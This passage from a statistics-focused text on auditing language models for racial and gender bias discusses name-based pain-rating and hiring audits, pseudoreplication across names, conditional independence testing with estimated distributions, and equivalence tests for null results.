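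### Eight patients with the same pain

Doctors in the United States give racial and ethnic minority patients less pain treatment than White patients. Young and Matthews tested whether language models do the same. They wrote six cases of acute pain, such as a broken thigh bone and a migraine, and gave each patient one of eight identities: a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. The prompt either stated race and sex or gave only a name, with two names per identity. The model rated the pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller. Young and Matthews compared each identity with the White man on the same case, using the same random seed where the model allowed it.

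In a pilot, the case also included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied that number in 61% to 100% of their answers. An audit using that case would find no bias in any model, because the model would copy the rating instead of assessing the patient, so the rating was removed.

The first study tested four models with downloadable weights and found no difference that survived correction for multiple comparisons. The second tested 24 configurations of 17 models, some of them with reasoning both on and off. It used the same six cases and, for 17 of the configurations, 50 cases that a clinician had written for an earlier benchmark, Q-Pain. Of 1,386 comparisons, 25 had a p-value below 0.05, and none survived a correction across the whole study. However, 672 of the comparisons used the six cases, where no result could have survived that correction. On the Q-Pain cases, no identity's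 pain rating differed from the White man's by more than 0.17 points, and equivalence tests, which a later section explains, ruled out differences of a full point.

Six differences survived a weaker correction, which covers only the seven comparisons for one model, cue and outcome. All six favoured Black patients and came from prompts that stated race. The Q-Pain cases gave 102 such groups of seven. If identity had no effect, one would still expect up to about five groups to contain a false alarm, and five groups contained a surviving difference. Only the shared direction of the differences suggests more than chance. Recommendations varied much more between models. One model recommended the high opioid dose for White men in 6% of its answers, and another in 93%.

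### A second study designed after the first

Young and Matthews designed the second study after seeing the results of the first. P-values from new calls are still valid, because an auditor may search freely and then test on fresh data. But the second study seems to include the 2,880 responses from the first, since the paper gives 58,080 as the total both for the second study and for the two together. If so, 112 of the 1,386 comparisons use responses that they had already analysed.

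They also looked at interim results while testing their analysis script. One corrected p-value moved from 0.064 to 0.044 between two runs on the same data because the script had drawn different random sign patterns. They raised the number of patterns from 10,000 to 200,000 and fixed the random numbers separately for each comparison. That was a sensible repair, but an analyst who sees the results first could also keep whichever run she prefers. They preregistered neither study and describe all their analyses as exploratory. This kind of freedom mostly produces false alarms, so it does little to weaken a finding of no differences, but it is a further reason to doubt the six differences that favoured Black patients.

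### Greg Baker

When the prompts gave only names, Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, rated White men's pain slightly lower than that of all seven other identities. The largest gap, with Hispanic women, was 0.12 points, with a p-value of 0.015 before correction and 0.103 after it. With one name per identity, this would have looked like a general tendency to rate White men's pain lower.

But two of the sixteen names belonged to White men. Greg Baker's average rating was 7.67, the lowest of all the names, and Todd Walsh's was 7.77, in the middle of the others. On average, the other identities scored 0.133 points above Greg Baker and only 0.010 above Todd Walsh.

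Greg Baker's low score may be luck. Each name received 30 whole-number ratings, which total 230 for him and between 232 and 235 for every other name. By chance alone, one of the two reference names would come last one time in eight. Young and Matthews did not test the differences between names, and they offer the explanation only as a hypothesis.

### Where the names come from

Labour economists call their experiments with fictitious résumés *correspondence audits*. Greg Baker was one of the example names in the best-known one, which Bertrand and Mullainathan reported in 2004 in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* They sent nearly 5,000 résumés in answer to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with White names needed to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and applicants with Black names needed to send about 15.

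They chose first names that were much more common among babies of one race in Massachusetts birth records from 1974 to 1979. They then asked 30 people in Chicago about each name and dropped the names that respondents did not link to the expected race. Maurice and Jerome, for example, were distinctively Black names in the records, but many respondents did not perceive them that way.

Kline, Rose and Walters repeated the experiment in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), with more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points.

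### Two lists of names or two races

Suppose an auditor has two distinctively White names and two distinctively Black ones. For every call, she tosses a coin to choose a list and draws a name from it at random. As with randomly drawn phrasings of a patient's gender, the p-value is then exact for testing the claim that the two lists, averaged over their names, get the same distribution of answers. That claim can be false because of a single unusual name.

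A model might ignore race but react a little to every name, so that approval rates vary across names around 50%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The average approval rates for two short lists of names would then typically differ by about 3 points because of which names the auditor picked. With enough calls, she would detect the difference.

| Calls per list | Chance of rejecting at the 5% level |
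|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24% |
| 10,000 | 65% |
| 100,000 | 88% |

These rejections are correct, but they are not evidence of an effect of race.

To draw a conclusion about race, the auditor has to treat the names as the units and ask whether the gap would be as large if the race labels were assigned to the names differently. She first averages the results of all the calls for each name. Suppose the averages are 7.4 for Emily, 7.2 for Allison, 6.9 for Lakisha and 6.8 for Tamika. There are six ways to label two of the four names White.

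| Labelled White | Labelled Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Emily, Allison | Lakisha, Tamika | +0.45 |
| Emily, Lakisha | Allison, Tamika | +0.15 |
| Emily, Tamika | Allison, Lakisha | +0.05 |
| Allison, Lakisha | Emily, Tamika | −0.05 |
| Allison, Tamika | Emily, Lakisha | −0.15 |
| Lakisha, Tamika | Emily, Allison | −0.45 |

The real labels give the largest gap, so the one-sided p-value is 1/6, the smallest possible value. A million calls per name would make the four averages more precise, but there would still be only six ways to label them. With $m$ names per group, there are $\binom{2m}{m}$ labellings.

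| Names per group | Labellings | Smallest one-sided p-value | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 |

With five names per group, a small p-value is possible but unlikely. If the approval rate varies across names within each group with a standard deviation of 3 points, and race shifts the rate by 3 points, a one-sided test needs about 13 names per group for 80% power, even with unlimited calls to the model.

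In *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), language models decided how much to invest in a startup whose founder had one of 36 names, six for each of six origins. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 offered more to founders with French names than to those with White American names, and a year later that gap had disappeared. The corrected p-value for this change is below 0.001 when the units are calls to the model and 0.131 when they are names, even though each name had 150 calls in each year. The audit also found that founders from elite universities got more money. The choice of names matters less for this result because every name appeared with both kinds of university. In 14 of 16 runs, at least 34 of the 36 names got more money when paired with the elite university.

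*Pseudoreplication* means counting repeated measurements of one unit as separate units. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which has about two billion data points, avoids it by averaging each entity's scores before any test. The hiring audit by Gao and colleagues accounts for repeated use of job postings but not of names, so its very small p-values apply to the particular lists of names it used.

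Young and Matthews had ten names per group for the Q-Pain cases. Each pair of names, one White and one from another group, appeared on five cases. Their test flips the signs of the 50 case averages separately. To test names, they could average the five cases for each pair and flip the signs of the ten results. The smallest possible one-sided p-value would then be 1/1,024.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) uses far more names, between 670 and 1,452 full names for each combination of race and gender. But its résumés also end with a clause about memberships and languages, and each racial group has only one such clause. As Keita and colleagues acknowledge, a racial gap could therefore come from that clause, however many names are used.

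### Nobody assigned race to names at random

An auditor can randomize which name goes into a prompt, but whether a name is a Black name is not randomized. *What is a randomization test?* uses the term *quasi-randomization test* for a test that shuffles something that was not randomized. Hemerik and Goeman (2019) warn in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* that confusing permutation tests with randomization tests can lead to invalid tests.

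*What is a randomization test?* reanalyses a hospital trial in Melbourne that illustrates the danger. Six wards lost some of their weekend services one after another, in random order, and the trial tested whether patients then stayed longer. Shuffling the order of the wards gave a p-value of 0.083 for a simple difference in average stay. Six other tests shuffled the patients' wards or months of admission, either as well as the order of the wards or instead of it, and gave p-values of 0.003 or less. But there was no good reason to treat wards or months as interchangeable, because wards have different specialties and some illnesses are seasonal.

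Relabelling names relies on a similar assumption. If race made no difference, the averages for the two lists would have to be exchangeable, as if the names had been assigned to the lists at random. This fails if the lists differ systematically in another way, such as how common their names are. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. Across 300,000 responses, gender affected the choice most, followed by the age associated with the name, its popularity and, last, race. If an auditor's Black names are rarer than her White ones, she has to match the lists on popularity and age, because adding more names of the same kind will not remove the difference.

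Social class is harder to match. When Morla and colleagues checked what their names conveyed, models identified the intended race almost perfectly, but the models' impressions of social class also varied with race. Bertrand and Mullainathan had tested whether class explained their results, and found little relationship between callbacks and the education of mothers who gave their children each name. But that evidence concerns employers, and a language model may have learned different associations.

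### Other cues, other conclusions

A result that holds for many names may not hold for other signals of race. In a study of 14.8 million prompts, Tonneau and colleagues used cues for race that included names, explicit labels, earlier conversations and African American English. The cues disagreed, as they did for gender, and at least two gave clearly opposite gaps in eight of the nine combinations of model and advice. An auditor who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the gap 32.4% of the time. Names rarely disagreed with the majority, but dialect did in six of the nine combinations.

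They also compared three lists of names with little overlap, using 50 names for each combination of race and gender. For a given race, the lists shifted the models' answers in almost the same way from prompt to prompt, with a correlation of about 0.99. But the shifts for Black and White names also had a correlation of about 0.99 with each other, so most of the agreement between lists may come from adding any name at all. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the lists agree about race, or that the choice of names hardly matters.

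The models often did not infer race from a name. When asked to guess the user's race, with "unknown" as an option, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 9% to 36% of the prompts with Black names, depending on the list of names, and for 99% of the prompts that explicitly labeled the user as Black. Morla and colleagues found a much higher recognition rate, possibly because they used surnames as well as first names. If a model doesn't connect a name with race, an audit using that name may find no gap even if the model would treat a patient differently if the prompt said the patient was Black.

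### Can an auditor vary race?

One objection is that no set of cues could isolate race, because race can't be varied on its own the way the dose of a drug can. Names, dialect, neighbourhood, schooling and class are part of what race means in a society. An auditor who matched her two groups on all of them might have nothing left to vary. On this view, "the effect of race with everything else equal" has no definite meaning, and different cues can be expected to produce different results.

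This is a good reason not to report a name effect as the effect of race. But the auditor assigned the names at random, so they can still use a valid p-value to establish that the model responds to the names. Bertrand and Mullainathan note that their effects are technically about the "racial soundingness of names", and Morla and colleagues likewise claim only to show a response to everything a name conveys. Such a response can be harmful whatever its cause. If a model rejects Lakisha and accepts Emily with the same résumé, Lakisha loses the interview whether the model reacted to race, class or an unfamiliar name.

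The cause of a gap matters more for a legal claim. Kline and colleagues explain that an employer whose decision depends on an applicant's perceived race has nominally violated the US Civil Rights Act, whatever the motive. A gap between two names doesn't by itself show that the model responded to the race the names suggest. The auditor could instead keep the name fixed and randomly describe the person as Black or White, but this tests the response to an explicit statement of race, which many real résumés don't contain.

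## Prompts taken from user conversations: unknown attribute distributions

The pain study used artificial names and patients. An auditor who wants realistic prompts can take them from real conversations, but she may not know how often each kind of prompt occurs or how users' gender and race vary between kinds. If she doesn't know how common each kind is, her p-value is still valid, but her conclusions about users in general are limited. Unless she assigns gender herself, however, not knowing how it varies with the prompt can make the p-value invalid.

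### Real prompts with substituted names

ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later conversations. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether the name changed the answers. They collected 1.1 million English prompts that subscribers had sent between late 2023 and 9 January 2024, and reran them with names drawn at random from lists associated with a gender or race. They used only the first message of each conversation, because a different first answer might have led the user to write a different second message.

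For each prompt, GPT-4o compared one answer given to a female name with one given to a male name, without being told which was which. It judged whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would fit a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would, or whether neither would. The reported score is the share of pairs that fit a stereotype minus the share that reversed one. Random variation produces both kinds of pair equally often, so it cancels out on average.

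In a random sample of conversations, the score was below 0.1% for all six models. For requests to write a story, it was above 2% for GPT-3.5-turbo and below 1% for the others. In GPT-4o-mini's answers, reversed stereotypes were about a tenth as common as stereotypes, whereas chance would produce equal rates. The quality of the answers did not differ significantly by gender or race. GPT-4o's judgements correlated strongly with people's for gender (0.86) but weakly for comparisons of Hispanic and White names (0.34), so the results on race are less reliable. All six models are now several generations old.

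Because the researchers drew the names, a randomization test would be valid however they had collected the prompts. The overall rate, however, depends on how common each kind of prompt is. If the score is 2% for stories and 0.05% for everything else, the overall rate is about 0.07% when stories make up 1% of use and about 0.25% when they make up 10%. Eloundou and colleagues kept at most 20,000 prompts for each of 66 tasks, which over-represents rare tasks, so they used a separate random sample for the overall rate. Even that sample represents only English prompts from subscribers in one period, and ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of conversations. A later section covers certificates that require the auditor to declare a distribution of prompts.

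Outsiders could not fully repeat the study, because OpenAI's API lacked the feature that stores names. They could put the name in a user profile instead, but this roughly halved the scores.

Swapping names also misses some forms of bias. Women and men may write differently and ask about different things. If a chatbot gives worse answers to a writing style more common among women, a prompt in that style will get a worse answer under either name.

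### When the auditor has only the logs

An auditor may be unable to rerun the prompts, for example because the company has withdrawn the model. She then has to work with the users' actual genders.

Suppose a careers chatbot scores cover letters from 0 to 10 and has each user's gender on file. It ignores the gender and gives every nursing letter an 8 and every engineering letter a 6.

| Letters | From women | From men | Score |
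|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for nursing | 80 | 20 | 8 |
| 100 for engineering | 20 | 80 | 6 |

Women average 7.6 points and men 6.4. If the auditor redraws each user's gender with a fair coin, the redrawn gaps centre on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.14 points. The observed gap of 1.2 points is more than eight standard deviations from zero, so she gets the smallest possible p-value and wrongly rejects the null hypothesis. If she instead redraws each nursing applicant as a woman with probability 80% and each engineering applicant as a woman with probability 20%, the redrawn gaps centre on 1.2 points and the p-value is about 0.54.

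Because there are only two kinds of letter, she doesn't need to know these percentages. She can shuffle the genders among the nursing letters and separately among the engineering letters, a method that *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls the *local permutation test*. Every shuffle here gives a gap of 1.2, so $p = 1$.

But the topic is only part of the template. If women's nursing letters are more often about midwifery, and midwifery letters score higher, shuffling within nursing repeats the original mistake on a smaller scale. Shuffling only among identical letters would avoid this, but it is impossible because no two real letters are alike.

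The example also requires the chatbot to receive the gender separately from the letter. If it received only the letter, its score for a given letter could not depend on the gender, and there would be nothing to test.

### Why some assumption is necessary

No test can solve this problem without further assumptions. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) considers the null hypothesis that $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$, where all three variables are continuous. It proves that, at any sample size, a test with a false alarm rate of at most $a$ for every distribution that satisfies this hypothesis also rejects with probability at most $a$ for every distribution that violates it. A valid test therefore has no more power than rejecting at random with probability $a$.

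The proof hides $X$ in the distant digits of $Z$. Suppose $X$ affects $Y$, and one observation has $Z = 0.4271$ and $X = 0.83$. Replace $Z$ with 0.427100000083. The new value is almost the same as the old one, but anyone who knows it exactly can read off $X$. Once the new $Z$ is known, $X$ adds no information about $Y$, so the null hypothesis is true for the altered data. A valid test must rarely reject for the altered data, and since the two data sets are nearly identical, it must rarely reject for the original data either. (The full proof uses binary digits and adds some noise to keep the variables continuous.)

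Only $Z$ has to be continuous, so the theorem also covers two genders and yes-or-no answers. Text is not continuous, but a similar argument, which is not in their paper, applies when no letter occurs twice. Suppose a chatbot favours women. Imagine that a random draw has fixed, for every possible letter, whether only women or only men would ever send it, with the same odds as in reality. A second chatbot is not given the sender's gender, but happens to score every letter as the first would have scored it for its sender. Its scores depend only on the letter, so the null hypothesis is true for it. Averaged over the random draws, however, its logs have the same distribution as those of the biased chatbot, as long as no letter repeats. A test that rejects at most 5% of the time for every unbiased chatbot therefore rejects for the biased one with probability at most 5% plus the probability that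 some letter repeats.

The theorem does not apply to an auditor who draws the names herself, because she knows the distribution of $X$ given $Z$ and only needs a test that is valid for that distribution. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) lists other assumptions that make useful tests possible, such as that this distribution can be estimated well or that it changes smoothly with $Z$.

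Shah and Peters propose a test that predicts $X$ and $Y$ separately from $Z$, multiplies the two prediction errors for each observation, and checks whether the products average zero. Suppose the auditor codes women as 1 and men as 0. She correctly predicts gender as 0.8 for nursing letters and 0.2 for engineering letters, but wrongly predicts a score of 7 for every letter. For nursing, the 80 women contribute $80 \times 0.2 \times 1 = 16$ and the 20 men contribute $20 \times (-0.8) \times 1 = -16$, so the products sum to zero, as they do for engineering. If she instead predicts 0.5 for every user's gender and still predicts 7 for every score, the products average 0.3, and the test will give false evidence that gender matters.

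The p-value is approximately valid in large samples if the two mean squared errors, multiplied together, shrink faster than $1/n$. With 10,000 letters, for example, both should be well below 0.01. The test can miss a chatbot that favours women on some letters and men on others, because the products may average zero.

*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) finds that poor predictions, meaning errors in estimating averages given $Z$, play a key role in false alarms for the kernel-based tests it studies. It argues that hidden dependence of the kind in the theorem does not explain why popular tests so often fail on real data.

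### How much an estimated distribution can inflate false alarms

An auditor with only logs can estimate the probability that a letter's sender is a woman, and redraw the genders with that probability. Berrett, Wang and colleagues derive a limit on the damage from estimation errors in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*. Let $Q_*^n$ be the true distribution of all $n$ genders given the templates, and $Q^n$ the estimated one. Under the null hypothesis,

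$$P(p \le a \mid Y, Z) \le a + d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Q_*^n, Q^n).$$

The last term is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. The auditor must choose the estimate and the test statistic without using the genders and scores under test.

Suppose the auditor estimates that women send 78% of nursing letters and 22% of engineering letters, when the true figures are 80% and 20%. A statistical model that smooths across topics would make this kind of error. The table shows the false alarm rate of a one-sided 5% test on the gap in average scores, with equal numbers of nursing and engineering letters.

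| Letters | False alarm rate | Upper limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 32% |
| 2,000 | 70% | 78% |
| 20,000 | nearly 100% | 100% |

More data make the problem worse, as with the faulty random number generator in the betting test. The limit is also nearly the best possible for the conditional randomization test, because some choice of statistic and level $a$ comes arbitrarily close to it as the number of redraws grows.

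For an attribute with two values, the excess is at most about the square root of the summed squared errors, if neither value is very rare. To guarantee an excess below 5 percentage points with 10,000 letters, the auditor would need to estimate the share of women with a typical error of no more than 0.05 percentage points.

She can reduce the error by estimating the shares from other letters, including ones without scores. If the estimate comes from a correct formula with $k$ unknown parameters, guaranteeing a small excess takes many more than $n \times k$ of these letters, or far more than 50,000 for 1,000 test letters and 50 parameters. An ordinary test statistic is often less sensitive to errors in the estimate than the worst case. In simulations by Berrett and colleagues with 50 test observations and 20 background variables, the false alarm rate was close to 5% once the separate sample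 was larger than the test sample. Those simulations used a correct formula and estimated only its coefficients. The rate rose further when the formula had the wrong shape.

Their conditional permutation test is often more robust. It reorders the observed genders instead of drawing new ones, so the total number of women stays the same, and it gives more weight to orders that are likely under the estimated distribution. Suppose that, in the data used for the estimate, women are twice as likely as men to fill in the gender field. The estimated odds of a woman are then twice the true odds for every letter, so true probabilities of 80% and 20% are estimated as about 89% and 33%. The permutation test remains exactly valid because the doubling affects all orders equally. But the test would not correct for the errors in the table's 78% and 22%, because they go in opposite directions.

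An auditor can also leave out letters for which she has a poor estimate of the attribute distribution. Berrett and colleagues did this when they tested whether the length of bicycle rides in Washington depended on the type of customer, given the route and time of day. They estimated the distribution of ride lengths from about 150,000 rides in other months and kept only test rides with enough similar rides in those data.

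### Letting a model generate the alternatives

Machine-learning models can estimate distributions that are too complicated for a simple formula. *Reconciling model-X and doubly robust approaches to conditional independence testing* (2022) noted that researchers widely used tests with learned distributions, although nobody had thoroughly investigated how robust these tests were.

Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, used such a model to find which parts of an input influence a classifier. To test a word in a film review, they hid it, had a version of BERT fill the gap, and compared the classifier's outputs for the original and altered reviews. With a target of at most 15% false discoveries, the method selected about 4% of 95,518 words, including "terrible" and "pleased".

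They tested whether the original output was unusually extreme compared with the outputs for replacement words. They did not test whether the output was independent of the word given the rest of the review, because that hypothesis would always be false. Their classifier is deterministic and returns exact probabilities, so almost any change of word alters the output slightly.

The method's selections depend on the replacements. In one photograph of an airship, an image model filled in a patch of empty sky unrealistically. The classifier's probability for "airship" fell from 97% to 81%, and the method selected the patch as important. Burns and colleagues found that poor replacements explained many of the method's counterintuitive selections.

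An auditor who uses a language model to fill in pronouns faces the same risk. If users write "she" in 80% of nursing letters but the language model does so in 95%, the original letters will differ from the altered ones even if the chatbot ignores pronouns. If the auditor can run the chatbot, she can avoid this comparison by having the language model draw a pronoun for each letter, running the chatbot only on these versions, and then redrawing the pronouns from the same language model for the test. The p-value is then valid because the language model's probabilities are the true assignment distribution, though unrealistic letters would limit what the result means for users.

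*Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test* (Salem, 2026) uses TabPFN, a model pretrained on artificial tables, for data in tables, such as loan applications. TabPFN estimates the distribution of one column given the others, and the test redraws the column from that estimate. In simulations at the 5% level, the false alarm rate ranged from 0 to 10% across eleven kinds of data. It was highest when two columns were strongly correlated, and Salem suggests that errors in the estimated distribution may explain why it exceeded 5%.

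These simulations are too small to show whether the test is valid. Each kind of data had only five repetitions, so the 10% corresponds to 2 false alarms in 20 tests. If the tests were independent and valid, two or more false alarms would occur about a quarter of the time. Across all eleven kinds of data, the reported rates correspond to about 8 false alarms in 280 tests, or 3%, but this average could be low even if the test gives too many false alarms when columns are correlated. Correlation is a particular concern for auditors because gender and race are often related to other columns in the table.

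### Errors add up in an adaptive audit

Berrett and colleagues assume independent observations, so their limit does not cover an auditor who picks letters from the logs adaptively. The auditor can use a betting test instead, but that also needs the correct distribution of the cue. Shaer and colleagues found in simulations that false alarms rose only when the estimated distribution was far from the true one, and they left a theory of such errors to future work.

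For two genders, a simple limit follows from their argument. Suppose the sender of a letter is a woman with probability $p$, while the auditor draws the dummy gender using the estimate $\hat p$. Under the null hypothesis, the real sender is a woman and the dummy a man with probability $p(1-\hat p)$, and the reverse has probability $(1-p)\hat p$. The bets are fair if these are equal, but they differ by $p - \hat p$. If this error is never larger than $e$ and the auditor stakes a fraction $v$ of her wealth, then

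$$E[S_t \mid \text{past}] \le (1 + ve)\,S_{t-1}.$$

Dividing the wealth after $t$ bets by $(1+ve)^t$ removes the possible unfair gain, so Ville's inequality applies to the result. The probability that the wealth reaches $1/a$ within $n$ bets is therefore at most $a(1+ve)^n$.

With half stakes and an error of up to 2 percentage points, the limit on the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 13.5% after 100 bets and reaches 100% after about 300. The actual rate may be much lower, since the limit is for the worst case, where every error helps the auditor's bets as much as possible. To keep the guarantee at 5%, she can require a wealth of $20 \times 1.01^t$ after $t$ bets, which is 54 after 100 bets. She can still detect a bias that makes her wealth grow by more than 1% per bet.

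The limit $e$ has to cover every kind of letter the auditor might choose, because an adaptive search can lead her to the worst estimates. Suppose women send 80% of nursing letters overall but 95% of those about midwifery, and midwifery letters get higher scores. If the auditor uses 80% for all nursing letters, the chatbot will seem to favour women in midwifery. She will then examine more midwifery letters, where her estimate is off by 15 percentage points.

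Some sequential tests do not require knowing the distribution of the cue. Grünwald and colleagues had called constructing such tests an open question, and *Distribution-uniform anytime-valid sequential inference and the Robbins-Siegmund distributions* (2023) gave an answer based on the two predictions that Shah and Peters use. The guarantee still depends on how well the auditor predicts both the gender and the score. If she can still run the chatbot, it is safer to take the logged letters, set the gender on file by a coin toss and have the chatbot score each letter again.

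## A preregistered hiring, lending and triage audit: what a null result can exclude

A valid p-value limits how often an audit raises a false alarm, but not how often it misses a real effect. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) ran a large audit and found no racial or gender gap that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They then asked how large a gap the audit could have missed.

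The audit was meant to check a surprising result about charity. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models assess invented requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, those with Black names scored 0.09 points higher than those with White names. When the models ranked requests side by side, those with Asian names placed 0.067 positions lower than those with White names, or about one place lower in every 15 rankings. The ranking showed no clear effect for Black names. If the answer format can turn an advantage into a penalty, that might explain why audits of the same models disagree.

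Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 profiles per domain from AgentFairBench and combined them with 40 full names, five for each pairing of four races and two genders. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. The study used 40,726 requests, including later additions.

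Some rankings were *transparent*, meaning that one application appeared four times under names associated with different races. In the *disguised* rankings, the four applications also differed in quality, and a balanced schedule put each race equally often at each quality level and in each position.

The audit's one primary test, fixed before data collection, was whether the gap between Black and White names in hiring differs between ratings and disguised rankings. The estimated difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. The audit also included 36 planned comparisons, one for each combination of three domains, three formats and four group contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White, and women against men). None was statistically significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

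### Why a large p-value is not evidence of equal treatment

A large p-value can mean that there is no real difference, or that the data are too few or too noisy to reveal one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call reporting such results as "no effect" one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. Facchini makes the same point about audits repeated over time, where failing to detect a change is not evidence that a model has stayed the same.

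In the hiring rankings, for example, Black names ranked 0.03 positions higher than White names, with a standard error of 0.09. If the true penalty for Black names were 0.067 positions, a 5% test with this standard error would still give a null result 88% of the time, compared with 95% if there were no penalty. A null result is therefore little evidence about whether the penalty exists.

### Detection limits and planted disparities

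The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that a test would detect with a given probability, usually 80%. For a two-sided 5% test on a large sample, it is about 2.8 standard errors. An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold for 80% of estimates to reach it.

| Gap between Black and White names | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
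|---|---|---|
| Rating, hiring | 0.023 points | 0.064 points |
| Rating, lending | 0.015 points | 0.042 points |
| Rating, triage | 0.009 points | 0.026 points |
| Ranking, hiring, original sample | 0.090 positions | 0.251 positions |
| Ranking, hiring, with later data | 0.027 positions | 0.074 positions |
| Ranking, lending | 0.047 positions | 0.132 positions |
| Ranking, triage | 0.083 positions | 0.232 positions |

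These figures depend on the statistical model being right. To check it, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and ran the analysis on the altered data. Disparities of 0.50 and 0.25 were estimated as 0.48 and 0.19. Those of 0.10 and 0.05 were estimated as 0.08 and 0.03, but with confidence intervals that included zero. The ranking penalty in Lukk's study falls between the two smallest planted disparities, where the check is least informative. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) uses the same kind of check in an audit of stereotype scores across languages.

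A disparity planted in the rankings tests the analysis but not whether the models detected the names, so Vohra and Ravikiran also gave their five models Lukk's original charity requests. The ranking gap for Asian names was −0.064 positions and the rating gap for Black names was +0.193 points, both in the published directions. But both intervals included zero, and if names had no effect, both signs would match by chance about one time in four.

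### Equivalence tests

The null hypothesis of an *equivalence test* is that the effect is at least as large as some margin $\Delta$, in either direction, so rejecting it is evidence that the effect is smaller than $\Delta$. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one against an effect of $+\Delta$ or more and one against an effect of $-\Delta$ or less. Both must reject, so the p-value of the equivalence test is the larger of the two. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$.

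For rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran set the margin at 0.067 positions, the largest ranking penalty that Lukk had reported. The original hiring sample was too small to pass ($p = 0.325$). They collected more data, and the combined estimate was +0.008 positions with a standard error of about 0.0265. The two tests are then

$$\frac{0.067 - 0.008}{0.0265} \approx 2.2 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.008 + 0.067}{0.0265} \approx 2.8,$$

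with p-values of about 0.013 and 0.002. The equivalence test therefore rejects with $p = 0.013$. The 90% interval runs from about −0.036 to +0.052, and they report its far end, 0.052, as the limit on any penalty. In their tables penalties have a minus sign, so 0.052 is actually the limit on an advantage for Black names, and the limit on a penalty is about 0.036.

The rankings in lending and triage could not have passed, whatever the estimate. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the estimate, which is 0.077 positions in lending and 0.137 in triage, so even an estimate of zero would have left effects of 0.067 positions inside the interval.

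The ratings in all three domains were precise enough to test for equivalence within a margin of 0.090 points, the published advantage for Black names. In lending, Black names scored 0.045 points higher, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.074. This gap would be significant on its own, with a p-value of about 0.002, but it was not significant after correction for 36 comparisons. The equivalence test also rejected a gap as large as the margin, so there may well be a real advantage, but one smaller than 0.090 points.

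A published effect is a sensible margin for testing whether that effect recurs, but smaller effects may still be harmful. Tomek and colleagues advise choosing the margin based on the consequences of acting on the result. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, recommend reporting the limit itself, because few people can justify a particular margin. A company that considers an effect of 0.03 positions important could then see that this audit, with its limit of 0.052, cannot rule out an effect of that size.

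The limit also applies only to the average over five models and 12 hiring profiles. For Claude Sonnet 5 alone, the original 95% interval for the ranking gap ran from −0.20 to 0.32 standard deviations.

An equivalence test needs more assumptions than a randomization test. An auditor can use the coin tosses alone to work out how her statistic behaves if names have no effect, but not how it behaves if the average gap is 0.067 positions, because that depends on which applications move and how far. Vohra and Ravikiran's tests instead rely on large-sample regression.

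### Adding data after seeing the result

Vohra and Ravikiran extended the hiring sample after seeing the first estimate, which they disclosed. They added 600 groups of four applications to the original sample of 150 groups. Five models ranked each new group, for a total of 12,000 new ranking positions. They kept the new data out of the 36 planned comparisons and described the result as a post-hoc extension, not a fixed-sample test.

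The pooled analysis treats the 750 groups as if their number had been fixed in advance. It also estimates a single gap for both periods, so if a provider had changed its model in between, the result would be an average of two different gaps.

An unplanned extension inflates the false alarm rate by an amount that depends on the rule for adding data. *Is N-Hacking Ever OK?* (Reinagel, 2023) simulated experiments with no real effect that began with samples of 8. Adding 4 observations at a time until $p$ fell below 0.05 or the sample reached 1,000 produced false alarms in 43% of the experiments. Adding data only if $p$ was between 0.05 and 0.10, and stopping at 32, produced them in 6.25%. According to the FDA's draft guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), choosing a trial's sample size from an interim estimate can more than double the false alarm rate of a standard analysis.

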